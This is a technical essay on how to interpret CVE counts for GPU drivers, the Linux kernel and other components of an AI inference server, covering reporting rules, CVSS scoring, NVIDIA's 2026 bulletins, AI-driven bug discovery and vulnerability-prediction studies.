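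Under the CVE Program's rules, one vulnerability is roughly one flaw that developers could fix independently of any other. If two functions each lack a length check, and a developer could fix one without fixing the other, the flaws should get two entries. A single flaw in shared code gets one entry, however many products contain that code. The CNA has to judge which flaws are separate, so a maker that treats ten similar bugs as one problem will have fewer entries.

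The CNA also decides whether a bug counts as a vulnerability. A company such as NVIDIA typically investigates each report and publishes the bugs it considers a security problem for customers. An open project that fixes hundreds of bugs a week may not have enough people to investigate each report. It can instead publish very few vulnerabilities, or publish almost every fix that might matter for security.

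### The Linux kernel's rules

The Linux kernel's developers became the kernel's CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in February 2024 and chose to publish CVEs for almost every possible vulnerability. Before then, other organisations assigned most kernel CVEs, and the developers often thought those assignments were wrong.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel's CVE team assigns a number to any bug fix that it identifies as a potential security issue. The team's reasoning is that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, since everything else on the machine depends on the kernel, and that developers often cannot tell at the time of the fix. The other rules are:

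- The team normally assigns a number only after a fix has reached a stable version of the kernel, though it can reserve one earlier on request.
- Each entry refers to the specific code change that fixed the bug.
- Versions that the stable-kernel team no longer supports get no new entries.
- If a Linux distribution introduced the bug through its own changes, the distribution has to deal with it.
- Anyone who disputes an entry has to take it up with the maintainers of that part of the kernel.
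- Users have to work out for themselves whether an entry affects their systems.

GPU drivers are hard to compare by CVE count because the thresholds for assigning CVEs differ. AMD's amdgpu driver is part of the Linux tree, so the kernel team's low threshold applies to it. NVIDIA's driver is outside the tree, so NVIDIA decides what to publish. If amdgpu had three times as many CVEs as NVIDIA's driver, the different thresholds might explain the whole gap.

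### What a severity score expresses

Many records include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score describes how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, but not how likely anyone is to attack it. Version 3.1 of CVSS, which NVIDIA used in May 2026, has this formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one security boundary:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

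Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded up to one decimal place (with a maximum of 10)

AV is the attack vector (such as network or local access), AC is the complexity of the attack, PR is the privileges it requires, and UI is whether another user has to do something. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The CVSS standard assigns a number to each possible value of these metrics.

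CVE-2026-24190, for example, is a missing permission check in NVIDIA's driver. GCVE's copy of the record lists NVIDIA's answers. The attacker needs local access (0.55) and an ordinary account (0.62), but no special conditions (0.77) and no help from another user (0.85), so exploitability is 1.83. NVIDIA rated all three losses as high (0.56 each), so impact is 5.87. The sum is 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8, the score in a UAE Cyber Security Council advisory.

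Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". CVE-2026-24187 scored 8.8, the highest in May. It has the same answers, except that its effects can cross a security boundary.

CVSS is a poor filter for threats to weights because it treats confidentiality and availability as equally important. With the same access requirements as CVE-2026-24190, a local flaw that only lets an attacker read all of the kernel's memory scores 5.5, and so does one that only lets the attacker crash the machine. A count of only "high" entries would omit both, although the first could expose the weights. CVSS's separate confidentiality rating is much more useful here than the total score.

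Scorers also disagree. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) rates that flaw high, at 7.1, while CVELogic's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) rates it medium. Tenable's score includes no loss of integrity, even though the description lists data tampering as a possible effect. Anyone counting severe vulnerabilities therefore needs to name the scorer.

### A procedure for the tally

1. **Fix a period, and decide which date counts.** Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) dates NVIDIA's May bulletin to 19 May, but it dates the individual CVE records to 26 May. A tally that stops on 20 May would include these entries by one date and miss them by the other.
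2. **Collect the makers' bulletins and the CVE records.** Bulletins show which entries a maker fixed together, and the records contain the details needed for filtering.
3. **Map each entry to a component by reading its description.** The product field can mislead. CVE-2025-23285 is a flaw in the Virtual GPU Manager, but its record gives the product as "GPU Display Drivers".
4. **Remove duplicates by CVE number.** The record for CVE-2026-24197, as republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists both NVIDIA's Tesla data-centre products and the Virtual GPU Manager. Adding up separate lists for the two would count it twice.
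5. **Drop other operating systems and products that the node doesn't run.** An operator should keep optional features that an attacker could switch on.
6. **Mark the entries that could expose memory or give an attacker control.** Control includes running the attacker's code and gaining privileges. This step uses the described effects and ignores the total score.

For the Linux kernel, steps 3 and 5 are easier than they look because the kernel team's vulnerability records name the affected source files. An operator can compare those names with the list of files in the node's build.

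Distributors' notices are less precise but quicker to read. Ubuntu's *USN-8748-1* (2026), which covers Ubuntu's kernel for NVIDIA systems, groups its fixes under 15 parts of the kernel. These include IPv4 networking, which the example node uses, and a memory controller driver for NVIDIA's Tegra line of Arm chips, which the node doesn't have. The notice also covers SCTP and TIPC, two less common network protocols, which stay in the tally if the node would load them on demand.

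### NVIDIA's May bulletin

NVIDIA calls its whole GPU driver the "display driver", even on data-centre chips that have no display. News reports give different counts of the flaws fixed in the May 2026 bulletin. ASCII's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* lists 13, TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14, and Tom's Guide's *Update your Nvidia GPU drivers now to protect your PC* lists 15.

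The right number is 15. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) lists 15 different CVE numbers. Two of them, CVE-2026-24200 and CVE-2026-24201, are in vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The other 13 match ASCII's list, so ASCII counted only the driver. TechRadar's count of 14 includes vGPU software, so it appears to be one short.

The severity ratings fit this reading. ASCII lists eight of the driver entries as high, and Tom's Guide counts nine high entries overall, so one of the two vGPU flaws must be rated high and the other lower.

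Of the 13 driver entries, 12 affect Linux, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (May 2026)* (2026). It omits only CVE-2026-24191, which Cybersecurity Help describes as a Windows flaw. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026), which covers Dell PCs, names only five driver CVEs, four of which are also on Tenable's list. The same bulletin can therefore give a correct count of 15, 13, 12 or 5.

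The best count for a Linux data-centre system is also 12. According to ASCII, NVIDIA released fixed Linux drivers for its Tesla products in three branches. Some of the 12 flaws may not affect every chip that those drivers support, so 12 is an upper limit for the B200.

None of the 15 descriptions mentions firmware. CVE-2026-24197 might involve it, since the flaw is in the code that reconfigures a GPU's partitions, but the description leaves this unclear.

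Seven of the 12 Linux entries get a mark:

| Described effect | CVEs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Could give an attacker control | CVE-2026-24187, 24190, 24192, 24193, 24194 | 5 |
| Could expose memory, without giving control | CVE-2026-24196, 24198 | 2 |
| Could only crash the system or alter data | CVE-2025-33221; CVE-2026-24182, 24195, 24197, 24199 | 5 |

One of these marks depends on which description we trust. Cybersecurity Help describes CVE-2026-24194 as a flaw in the UVM driver that can only stop the service. According to the CVE text in Vulners' *CVE-2026-24194*, the flaw is in the driver's kernel-mode layer and might lead to privilege escalation and information disclosure. ASCII groups it with the flaws that could let an attacker run code. The CVE text should take priority because it is part of the official record, but using Cybersecurity Help's description would reduce the number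 of marks to six.

CVE-2026-24198 is also a weak case, because an attacker must already have high privileges and, according to the advisory, the flaw exposes only a limited amount of memory.

Cybersecurity Help rates all 12 flaws as requiring local access, although its text mentions a "remote attacker" for two of them. Someone who can only send prompts could not use any of them directly, and taking over vLLM first would already give that person the weights. The marked entries matter most when the attacker starts from another program on the node, such as a monitoring agent that can use the GPU but cannot read vLLM's memory.

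OSG (2026), which supports a computing grid for researchers, applied a similar filter. It told its members that the Linux driver flaws seemed the most relevant to them, although NVIDIA had also fixed flaws in two serving programs, Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM. That focus makes sense for a grid, where many users run their own programs on shared machines.

### September's 114 entries

The bulletin that NVIDIA published on 30 September 2026 was far longer. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports 114 CVEs, 98 of them in the display driver. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme* puts the other 16 in vGPU software. It also gives severity totals for the whole bulletin, and subtracting Security NEXT's driver figures from those gives the vGPU column:

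| Severity | Display driver | vGPU software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 63 | 13 | 76 |
| Medium | 35 | 2 | 37 |
| All | 98 | 16 | 114 |

The only critical entry is CVE-2026-47574, a flaw in the Linux vGPU manager that HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists with a score of 9.9. The example node gives whole GPUs to one system and doesn't use vGPU software, so step 5 removes all 16 vGPU entries, including this one.

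It is harder to say how many of the remaining 98 affect the node. Security NEXT reports flaws in the Windows and Linux drivers, and in firmware as well as the kernel-mode layer, but doesn't give a number for each. If Linux had the same share as in May (12 of 13), it would account for about 90. That is only a guess from a small sample, so it is safer to report 98 as an upper limit. The bulletin also covers products much older than the B200, including GeForce 700 series cards. An exact count would require checking each of the 98 records, which would also give the number of firmware entries.

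The driver's count rose about 7.5-fold, from 13 to 98, in a little over four months. None of Security NEXT, DonanımHaber and HardverFokusz.hu gives a cause. The mix of severities hardly changed, with 62% of the driver entries rated high in May and 64% in September. This is some evidence that NVIDIA didn't simply start publishing more minor bugs, though both percentages rely on its own ratings. Code quality doesn't usually fall that much in four months, so more searching for bugs is a plausible explanation.

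### Counts for other components

Websites that total CVEs by product are unreliable for NVIDIA. In mid-November 2026, the vulnerability tracker stack.watch showed 78 entries for the display driver since 2018, but NVIDIA's September bulletin alone had 98.

According to the site, entries may have a different product name. For example, its list of recent vulnerabilities includes three TensorRT-LLM flaws from October 2026 with no product name, and TensorRT-LLM doesn't appear in the site's product totals.

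The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, has the same problem. The stack.watch total is one, but CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2025-23359 and CVE-2025-23266 all concern the toolkit, so the real number is at least three. Flaws like these can let a malicious container take over the host.

Stack.watch lists 65 entries for Triton, while vuln.today, a similar site, lists 40. NVIDIA has continued to disclose vulnerabilities. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) covers one set of fixes, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) reported more vulnerabilities on 9 September.

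The example node runs vLLM, so the relevant total is vLLM's, not Triton's. The vLLM project publishes its security advisories on GitHub, and an operator can check each one against the installed version. The tally should also include vulnerabilities in PyTorch and the other libraries that vLLM loads.

For server firmware, vuln.today lists 19 entries for the DGX A100, 15 for the DGX H100 and nine under the general name "BMC firmware". The DGX machines are complete servers that NVIDIA sells, and both models are older than the B200. An operator whose server comes from another maker needs that maker's bulletins instead.

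AMD's driver is the obvious comparison for NVIDIA's, though it is not on the example node. Counting its CVEs means searching the kernel team's records for files in amdgpu's directory, then checking AMD's own advisories for entries with other numbers. Rankiteo's *Nvidia and AMD* describes CVE-2026-43603, a flaw in AMD's Linux GPU driver that lets an application crash the system through a memory-management call. It would count towards the driver's total but would not get a mark, because a crash doesn't reveal the weights.

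### The CVE column for the example node

The table gives the available counts for the node. The periods differ, so the figures should not be added together.

| Component | CVEs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel and its own drivers | Countable from the kernel team's records | Entries for source files in the node's build |
| NVIDIA kernel-mode and UVM drivers | 12 in May 2026, 7 of them marked; up to 98 in September | Linux only in May; Windows and firmware included in September |
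| GPU firmware | None named in May; at least 1 in September | Part of the September figure above |
| CUDA libraries | 41 to 45 | Product totals for the CUDA Toolkit, including developer tools that a server may not need |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | At least 3 | Entries from 2024 and 2025 |
| vLLM | Countable from the project's advisories | Entries for the installed version and its libraries |
| Server and BMC firmware | 15 to 19 | Product totals for older DGX servers |
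| vGPU software | 0 | The 18 entries from May and September don't apply |

Which component looks worst depends on the filter. The next table uses the product totals from the two tracking sites, despite their gaps, because they cover several components using one method. It includes Triton as the serving program because the sites have totals for it.

| Filter | Components, from most CVEs to fewest |
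|---|---|
| All entries on stack.watch | Virtual GPU Manager (100), display driver (78), Triton (65), CUDA Toolkit (45) |
| The same, without vGPU software | Display driver (78), Triton (65), CUDA Toolkit (45) |
| Entries on vuln.today, without vGPU software | Display driver (65), CUDA Toolkit (41), Triton (40), DGX H100 firmware (15) |
| Flaws that a remote user could exploit without logging in | Triton (at least 1), display driver (none of May's 12) |

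The Triton entry in the last row is CVE-2026-24207. According to vuln.today, it lets unauthenticated attackers bypass a login check over the network and might help them run their own code.

The confidential configuration changes the ranking again because the BMC's entries no longer count, while all of the NVIDIA driver's still do. The Container Toolkit's entries also drop out if it runs only on the host. But a guest that runs only the serving program has few other programs from which an attacker could exploit a local flaw in the driver. An operator worried mainly about hostile users would therefore do better to start with the serving program's advisories, even though the driver has more CVEs. The driver is the better place to start on an ordinary node where several teams run their own software.

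## How discovery effort and reporting rules change CVE counts

A CVE count can rise steeply even if the code has not changed, which makes jumps like NVIDIA's between May and September 2026 hard to interpret. Any published count is the product of three quantities:

C = D × f × r

Here C is the number of published CVEs, D is the number of flaws in the code during the period, f is the share of those flaws that somebody finds, and r is the share of found flaws that get a CVE entry. The equation is true by definition. Only C is public, but security depends mostly on D, which nobody knows.

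Suppose two companies sell the same driver, with a million lines of code and 1,000 flaws (these numbers are invented). In one year, the first company finds 5% of the flaws and publishes 40% of those, which makes 20 CVEs. The second finds 10% and publishes 80% of those, which makes 80. The code is identical, but the second company has four times the CVEs and four times the vulnerability density (known vulnerabilities per thousand lines). If both fix what they find, the second company's customers are better off, because it has removed 100 flaws instead of 50. Even if the second company's driver had started with only 500 flaws, it would have published 40 CVEs, twice as many as the first company.

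### Two jumps in the Linux count

The Linux kernel's CVE count has jumped twice since the start of 2024, for different reasons. The first jump followed a change in reporting, when the kernel's developers began assigning CVEs themselves in February 2024. In *Automated kernel CVE backports*, a talk proposal from the Linux company Red Hat, Wilson (2026) writes that the number of kernel CVEs "skyrockets" from that point, while Red Hat's team of kernel developers did not grow to match.

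The second jump came in 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, published a graph of CVEs fixed per release. According to Tom's Hardware, it shows roughly 500 for much of the 6.x series, more than 1,000 for Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. These figures are read from the graph, and Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives higher ones, about 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2.

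Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes in kernel 6.19 (*Development statistics for 6.19*) and 14,251 in the next release, 7.0 (*Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*). The number of CVEs fixed at least doubled while the number of changes stayed level. The reporting rules dated from 2024, so the most likely cause is a rise in f, the share of flaws found.

The timing is consistent with AI tools having improved. Linux 6.19 came out on 8 February and 7.0 on 12 April. In *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, an interview from late March, Kroah-Hartman said that AI-written reports had suddenly become real about a month earlier. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, also suspected AI tools when he saw more patches than usual, according to *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026). Some CVE records explicitly credit AI-assisted analysis. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось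 к 2000 на релиз* (unclestephen, 2026), a post on a Russian Linux site, lists four such records for flaws in Intel's graphics driver.

But the second jump almost disappears if we count CVEs by publication date. Linuxiac (2026) reports 2,308 kernel CVEs for the first half of 2026, or about 89 a week. Kroah-Hartman's *Linux in the Land of LLMs* gives 100 a week for 2025. Adding the 481 entries published between 1 July and 23 July raises the 2026 average to only about 96 a week. The 2025 rate may be high because many of the entries were for fixes from earlier releases, though his slides do not break the figure down.

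Publication dates also depend on when people review the CVEs. Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, pointed out that the kernel team had published 432 CVEs between the morning of 19 July and the afternoon of 20 July. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, replied that six weeks of conferences and holidays had put him far behind on reviews, and that he had caught up over a weekend. On a chart of daily counts, clearing that backlog would look like a surge in vulnerabilities.

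### Flaws fixed and flaws introduced

The 1,500 vulnerabilities in Kroah-Hartman's graph for Linux 7.2 are flaws that the release fixed, not flaws it introduced. According to unclestephen, he answered "Fixed" when asked which of the two the graph showed. Posting as gregkh, he also said that Linux 5.15 introduced the most CVEs and that he did not know why.

Counts of introduced flaws are biased against older releases, because people have had more years to find flaws in them. Kernel developers usually label a fix with the change that caused the bug. In 2022 LWN, a Linux news site, used these labels to compare the number of bugs each release had introduced with the number it had fixed. Releases from Linux 5.0 onwards seemed to fix more than they introduced. When Corbet (2025) repeated the analysis in *Development statistics for 6.17*, the starting point had moved to 5.8, because people had found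 more bugs in the older releases.

Corbet noted that 16 releases had come out between the two analyses, but the crossover had moved by only eight. He writes that, with "enough handwaving", this could mean a release may one day turn out to have fixed more bugs than it introduced. Both analyses cover bugs in general, and CVEs are only some of those.

The labels depend on each team's habits. Kernel networking code has an unusually high number of recorded bugs, and a reader commenting on Corbet's article suggested two reasons unrelated to code quality. The networking maintainers started requiring the labels before other teams did. Many other teams also fold early fixes into the original change, so those bugs never appear in the history.

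### Fuller reporting and the cost of triage

Kroah-Hartman presents the high Linux count as a sign of good reporting. His ranking for the first half of 2026, as relayed by Linuxiac, has Linux first with 2,308 CVEs, Google second with 1,752 and Microsoft fourth with 843. He argues that companies such as Microsoft and Apple report only the flaws they rate as high, while an open-source project has to report everything because it cannot know how people use its code.

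He is right that vendor totals are a poor way to compare security. His claim about high ratings does not hold for every company, since more than a third of the driver flaws in NVIDIA's September bulletin had a medium rating. Firefox shows more clearly how much the rules matter. It had 255 entries in the same half-year, but one of its CVEs covers 155 flaws and another covers 110 (OpenNET, 2026). Counting each of those flaws separately would raise Firefox's total to 518.

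However, fuller reporting does not explain why the number fixed per release rose so much in 2026, two years after the rules changed.

A complete list can also be too long to use. Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, concluded that it is "not feasible" to prioritise individual kernel changes at this volume. He would like to install every update each week, but says practical constraints keep preventing it. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) mentions long quality checks and contractual obligations as obstacles in large organisations.

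Kroah-Hartman advises operators to run the latest kernel or to automatically compare each CVE's files with those in their own build. He says this comparison normally leaves about 10% of the CVEs. At that rate, the July batch would shrink from 432 entries to about 43. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Meissner (2026) writes that the Linux company SUSE had already automated much of this work because there were thousands of kernel CVEs in 2024 and 2025.

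Another reply tested whether AI models could do the rest. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, who works on the kernel at the Linux vendor CIQ, used several Claude models to assess all 481 CVEs published since 1 July. Each round of analysis was more expensive than the last and received only the entries that the previous round had not dismissed:

| Stage | CVEs left |
|---|---|
| Start | 481 |
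| After a check of the CVE records | 267 |
| After reading the fixes | 63 |
| After a detailed analysis of the source | 27 |
| Described as serious in the final report | 9 |

The whole exercise cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE. Alsawaf's report concludes that none of the flaws was an emergency for everyone, but a few were urgent for particular setups.

At least one of the dismissals looks wrong. The triage put CVE-2026-53359 among the 472 entries that need no urgent patch, on the grounds that developers had already fixed it. But nearly every new kernel CVE already has a fix, so that reason would dismiss almost all of them, and a fix doesn't protect a server that hasn't installed it. According to OpenNET's *GhostLock, BadEpoll и Januscape*, the flaw lets an attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine attack the host, and its finder has released code that crashes the host.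 The flaw directly threatens model weights in an ordinary VM rented from a cloud provider.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If people keep fixing flaws faster than developers add them, D should fall, and eventually the count should too. In the 2000s, researchers debated whether this happens in practice.

Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) questioned whether searching for vulnerabilities was worth the effort. Fixing a flaw helps if attackers would otherwise have found it. But attackers can also learn about the flaw from the published fix and attack everyone who has not updated. If software contains so many flaws that fixing some barely reduces the number left, and if attackers would rarely have found the same ones, the search could do more harm than good. Rescorla used a US government database of published vulnerabilities to check whether discoveries in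 a piece of software became rarer over time. He could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, even though he chose assumptions that favoured the search where he could.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Their study covered seven and a half years and 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for auditing their code. They traced when the faulty code behind each of 140 vulnerabilities entered the system. Of these vulnerabilities, 62% were already in the first version studied. That version was also the source of 61% of the code in the last version, so the old code had roughly its proportional share of the flaws.

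There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these oldest flaws became less frequent, but the decline was slow. The median lifetime of an old flaw was at least 2.6 years.

Old flaws must be counted separately from new ones to show whether the old ones are running out. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and people find and fix 10% of the remaining flaws each year. If developers add no new flaws, people find 100 in the first year, 90 in the second and 66 in the fifth. If developers add 100 new flaws a year, people find 100 every year, even though the original flaws are running out.

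Another possible explanation for OpenBSD's decline is that people searched the old code less over time. Report data alone cannot rule this out, because a drop in f and a drop in D have the same effect on the count.

In 2026, somebody used an AI tool to find GhostLock, a futex flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2011. OpenNET traces another Linux flaw found that year, CVE-2026-53359, to a mistake made 16 years earlier. Both survived years of searching in some of the most closely examined code in the world, so a falling count may mean only that people have found most of what their current tools can find. Kroah-Hartman expects the supply of bugs to run down, but he told the mailing list that digging out would take "a very long 18 months at the least".

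### What AI search changes for defenders and attackers

AI has made searching for vulnerabilities cheap. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* describes a case in which an unnamed person examined 200 targets in three days, spent $10,000 on model use and got 108 verified critical findings, or about $93 per finding. The slides do not identify the targets or the verifiers, so this evidence is anecdotal.

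Easier searching weakens part of Rescorla's argument. He doubted that attackers would find the same flaws as defenders, but people who use the same tools on the same code tend to get the same results. Root.cz's *Linus Torvalds si stěžuje na záplavu AI hlášení v bezpečnostním mailing listu* gives the example of DirtyDecrypt, a kernel flaw reported after developers had already fixed it. The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* reports that Torvalds told kernel developers that if they found a bug with AI, "100 other people also found it". The number is a figure of speech, but if he is even partly right, leaving a flaw unfixed has become much riskier.

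Rescorla's other worry, that fixes help attackers, has become more serious. Techzine's *Het regent Linux-kwetsbaarheden* reports that the finder of Dirty Frag, another kernel flaw, had to publish in a hurry because a third party had deduced the flaw from a quietly released fix. Kroah-Hartman's slides put the average time until attackers exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026, meaning that exploitation on average came before the fix or the announcement. The slides give no source for these figures.

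Attackers can use the same models. TechSpot (2026) credits GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with helping to find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects. Anyone can download that model and run it privately, so no provider would notice what they search for.

Maintainers also have to answer false alarms, which attackers can ignore. Kroah-Hartman estimates that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. According to Tom's Hardware, the networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski judged that between a third and a half of 648 patches in one development cycle were low-priority changes driven by AI. Some maintainers have responded by deleting code. One removed FreeVxFS, a driver for a decades-old file system, because it now mostly gave automated bug checkers something to report. Deleting code reduces both the number of flaws and the size of the source tree, although an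 inference node would probably never have loaded that driver.

### Closed firmware

Outsiders cannot search NVIDIA's GPU firmware the same way. Techzine explains that tools can translate machine code back into something like source code, but the result is only a good guess at the original, and logic errors are especially hard to find in it. Compression, encryption and code built into the chip make the search even harder. For outside researchers, f is therefore probably much lower for the firmware than for the open kernel modules, so a short list of firmware CVEs is weak evidence that the firmware has few flaws.

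The maker doesn't have this limitation. Xakep (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities in July 2026 and linked the increase to AI. One Microsoft system scans important Windows binaries, and several models then check the possible flaws before a person does. NVIDIA could do the same with its firmware and may already have started, which would help explain September's 98 entries. But customers can't tell from the bulletin how thoroughly NVIDIA searched.

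An attacker who has stolen the firmware's source code, or has the time to reverse-engineer the binary, may know of flaws that the public doesn't, and the CVE count doesn't include those flaws.

### What can be corrected

Differences in reporting are the easiest to reduce. Anyone comparing two components can apply the same rule to both, such as counting only flaws that could expose memory or give an attacker control, and can count flaws bundled into one CVE entry separately. This works only for published flaws, so the counts still miss any that a vendor fixed silently.

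Differences in search effort are correctable if someone controls the search. Give the same tool the same budget on two drivers, have people verify the findings under the same rule, and f and r should be roughly equal for both. The ratio of the two counts is then an estimate of the ratio of their flaws:

C₁ / C₂ ≈ D₁ / D₂

The tool may still be better at finding flaws in one kind of code than another. A model might find more flaws in Linux than in an unfamiliar driver with just as many, because it was trained on years of public kernel fixes.

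In old data, where nobody controlled the search effort, the age of each flaw at discovery can make comparisons fairer. For example, we can compare the flaws found within a year of Linux 6.9's release with those found within a year of 7.0's. This removes the effect of the extra time people have had to search 6.9, but not the effect of better tools, since people searched 6.9 in its first year without the AI models of 2026. Age can also reflect who is looking. Qu (2026) found that kernel bugs lasted 0.88 years on average when their own author fixed them and 2.59 years when somebody else did. Both averages leave out undiscovered bugs, so true lifetimes are longer.

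Two independent searches of the same code can even give a rough estimate of D. If one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 50 and 20 are in both, the second search found half of what the first one did. It probably found about half of all the flaws, so the total is around 100. The general formula is

D ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both. But the duplicate reports that annoy Torvalds are a bad sign for this method. If both searches use similar models and 40 flaws overlap, the estimate falls to 50, even if the true total is still 100. Flaws that neither tool can recognise don't affect the estimate at all.

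Only NVIDIA can run this kind of comparison on the GPU firmware's source code. It could run one tool with the same budget on the firmware and on its open kernel modules, then publish the number of verified flaws in each and when each flaw entered the code. NVIDIA could do this without releasing any source code, and the results would be more useful to buyers than another total from its security bulletins.

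## Whether code size and past vulnerabilities predict new ones

The case for a small trusted base rests on three premises:

1. More code contains more defects.
2. A steady share of defects are vulnerabilities.
3. Removing code removes its share of the vulnerabilities.

Together they give a simple estimate:

V ≈ L × d × s

The number of vulnerabilities in a program equals its number of lines, multiplied by the number of defects per line and the share of defects that are vulnerabilities. If defects per line and that share were the same in all code, halving the code would halve the vulnerabilities.

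Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, make this argument for operating-system kernels. They cite published estimates of d ranging from 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines. Even at 0.5, Linux's 26 million lines at the time would have contained about 13,000 bugs.

That twelvefold range is a problem for the first premise. At 6 faults per thousand lines, NVIDIA's 1.17 million lines of kernel modules would have about 7,000 defects. At 0.5, AMD's larger driver, with 1.6 million lines excluding headers, would have 800. The range matters less when the sizes are very different. Even at the highest rate, the seL4 microkernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C would have around 50 defects if nobody had proved the code correct. Size is therefore a good reason to expect fewer bugs in a microkernel than in Linux, but it isn't enough to tell which of two GPU drivers has more.

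The share of defects that are vulnerabilities also varies. A bug in code that parses untrusted input is more likely to be a security problem than the same bug in code that only an administrator can run. The programming language matters too. Wang and Oswald mention efforts to write small trusted operating systems in memory-safe languages, which prevent some dangerous kinds of bug without making the code smaller. Defenders of the premise can reply that these differences average out over millions of lines, and that almost any bug in a kernel might be exploitable. The differences are more likely to average out across a whole kernel than within one driver.

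How much removing code improves security depends on which code is removed. Deleting a driver that the server never loads shrinks the source tree but removes no flaw that an attacker could use. Redesigns can also move code to a place where it can still read the weights, as Glider does, or add new code with its own bugs. But when code is removed entirely rather than moved, its flaws are removed too, including any that nobody has found.

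Small size can also make a proof of correctness feasible, an argument that needs none of these premises. Biggs and colleagues credit seL4's small size with this, and Anderson wanted a small reference monitor for much the same reason. The argument is strong for code the size of seL4, but it gives little reason to cut a million-line driver to 900,000 lines.

### Vulnerability density

People use vulnerability density, the number of known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, to compare components of different sizes.

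NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin lists 13 CVEs in the driver, and its September bulletin lists 98. With 1.17 million source lines, that is 0.011 CVEs per thousand lines in May and 0.084 in September. The driver would have had to grow to 8.8 million lines in about four months to keep the May density. Debian's line counts for two branches of the driver differ by only about 10%, so almost all of the change must come from the number of flaws that people found and published.

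In both densities, the CVEs and the line count cover different code. The line count includes only the open kernel modules, while the CVEs also include flaws in Windows drivers and, in September, in firmware. Adding the 0.65 to 1.9 million lines estimated for the GSP's firmware would reduce the September density to between 0.032 and 0.054. Choosing what to count can therefore change the density by a factor of two or more.

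Vulnerability density can also rise when a component becomes safer. Suppose a hypothetical driver has a million lines of code and 100 known vulnerabilities, and its developers remove 500,000 lines of display code that contained 10 of them. The driver now has 90 known vulnerabilities in 500,000 lines, so its density has risen from 0.10 to 0.18 per thousand lines.

### Ranking the files of one product

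"Predicting vulnerabilities" can mean ranking the files within one product, comparing different products, or forecasting how many flaws people will find. The best-known studies are about ranking. Researchers describe each file with a set of measurements, and a statistical model flags the files that look vulnerable. They then report two numbers:

precision = flagged files that are vulnerable / all flagged files

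recall = flagged files that are vulnerable / all vulnerable files

Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and low recall means that the model misses vulnerable files.

In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues studied the Mozilla browser suite as of January 2007. They traced security advisories to the code changes that fixed the flaws, and found that 424 of 10,452 components, or 4%, had been vulnerable. A component was typically a source file and its header. One version of their model used the other files each component imports, and another used the functions it calls. They trained both on a random two-thirds of the components and tested them on the rest, repeating this 40 times.

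The version with function calls had an average precision of 0.70, and the version with imports had an average recall of 0.45. Later papers quote the two figures together as if one model had achieved both. Another headline result is that the top 30 components contained 82% of the vulnerabilities that the best possible choice of 30 would have caught, which is easy to misread as 82% of all vulnerabilities.

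Imports are useful predictors because they show what a component does. The four components with the most advisories all dealt with scripts, which let websites run code in the browser. Of the 14 components that imported one particular header file, 13 had needed security fixes. Neuhaus and colleagues found no similar relationship between code complexity and vulnerabilities.

They also concluded that past vulnerabilities are a poor guide to future ones, because most of the vulnerable components had only one advisory. But their follow-up data suggest otherwise. By late July 2007, Mozilla's developers had changed 149 components in response to new advisories, and 81 of these had already needed a security fix before January. New advisories led to changes in 19% of the 424 components with a past vulnerability, compared with 0.7% of the others. A prediction made in January that listed those 424 components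 would have had a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.54.

This is the best evidence here that a vulnerability history helps direct audits. It may partly reflect where people looked, since finding one flaw in a file gives them good reason to search it for more. The list would also have missed the 68 components that needed their first fix. The model might help with those. Saarland University, where Neuhaus worked, published ten components the model had flagged, and five later needed security fixes.

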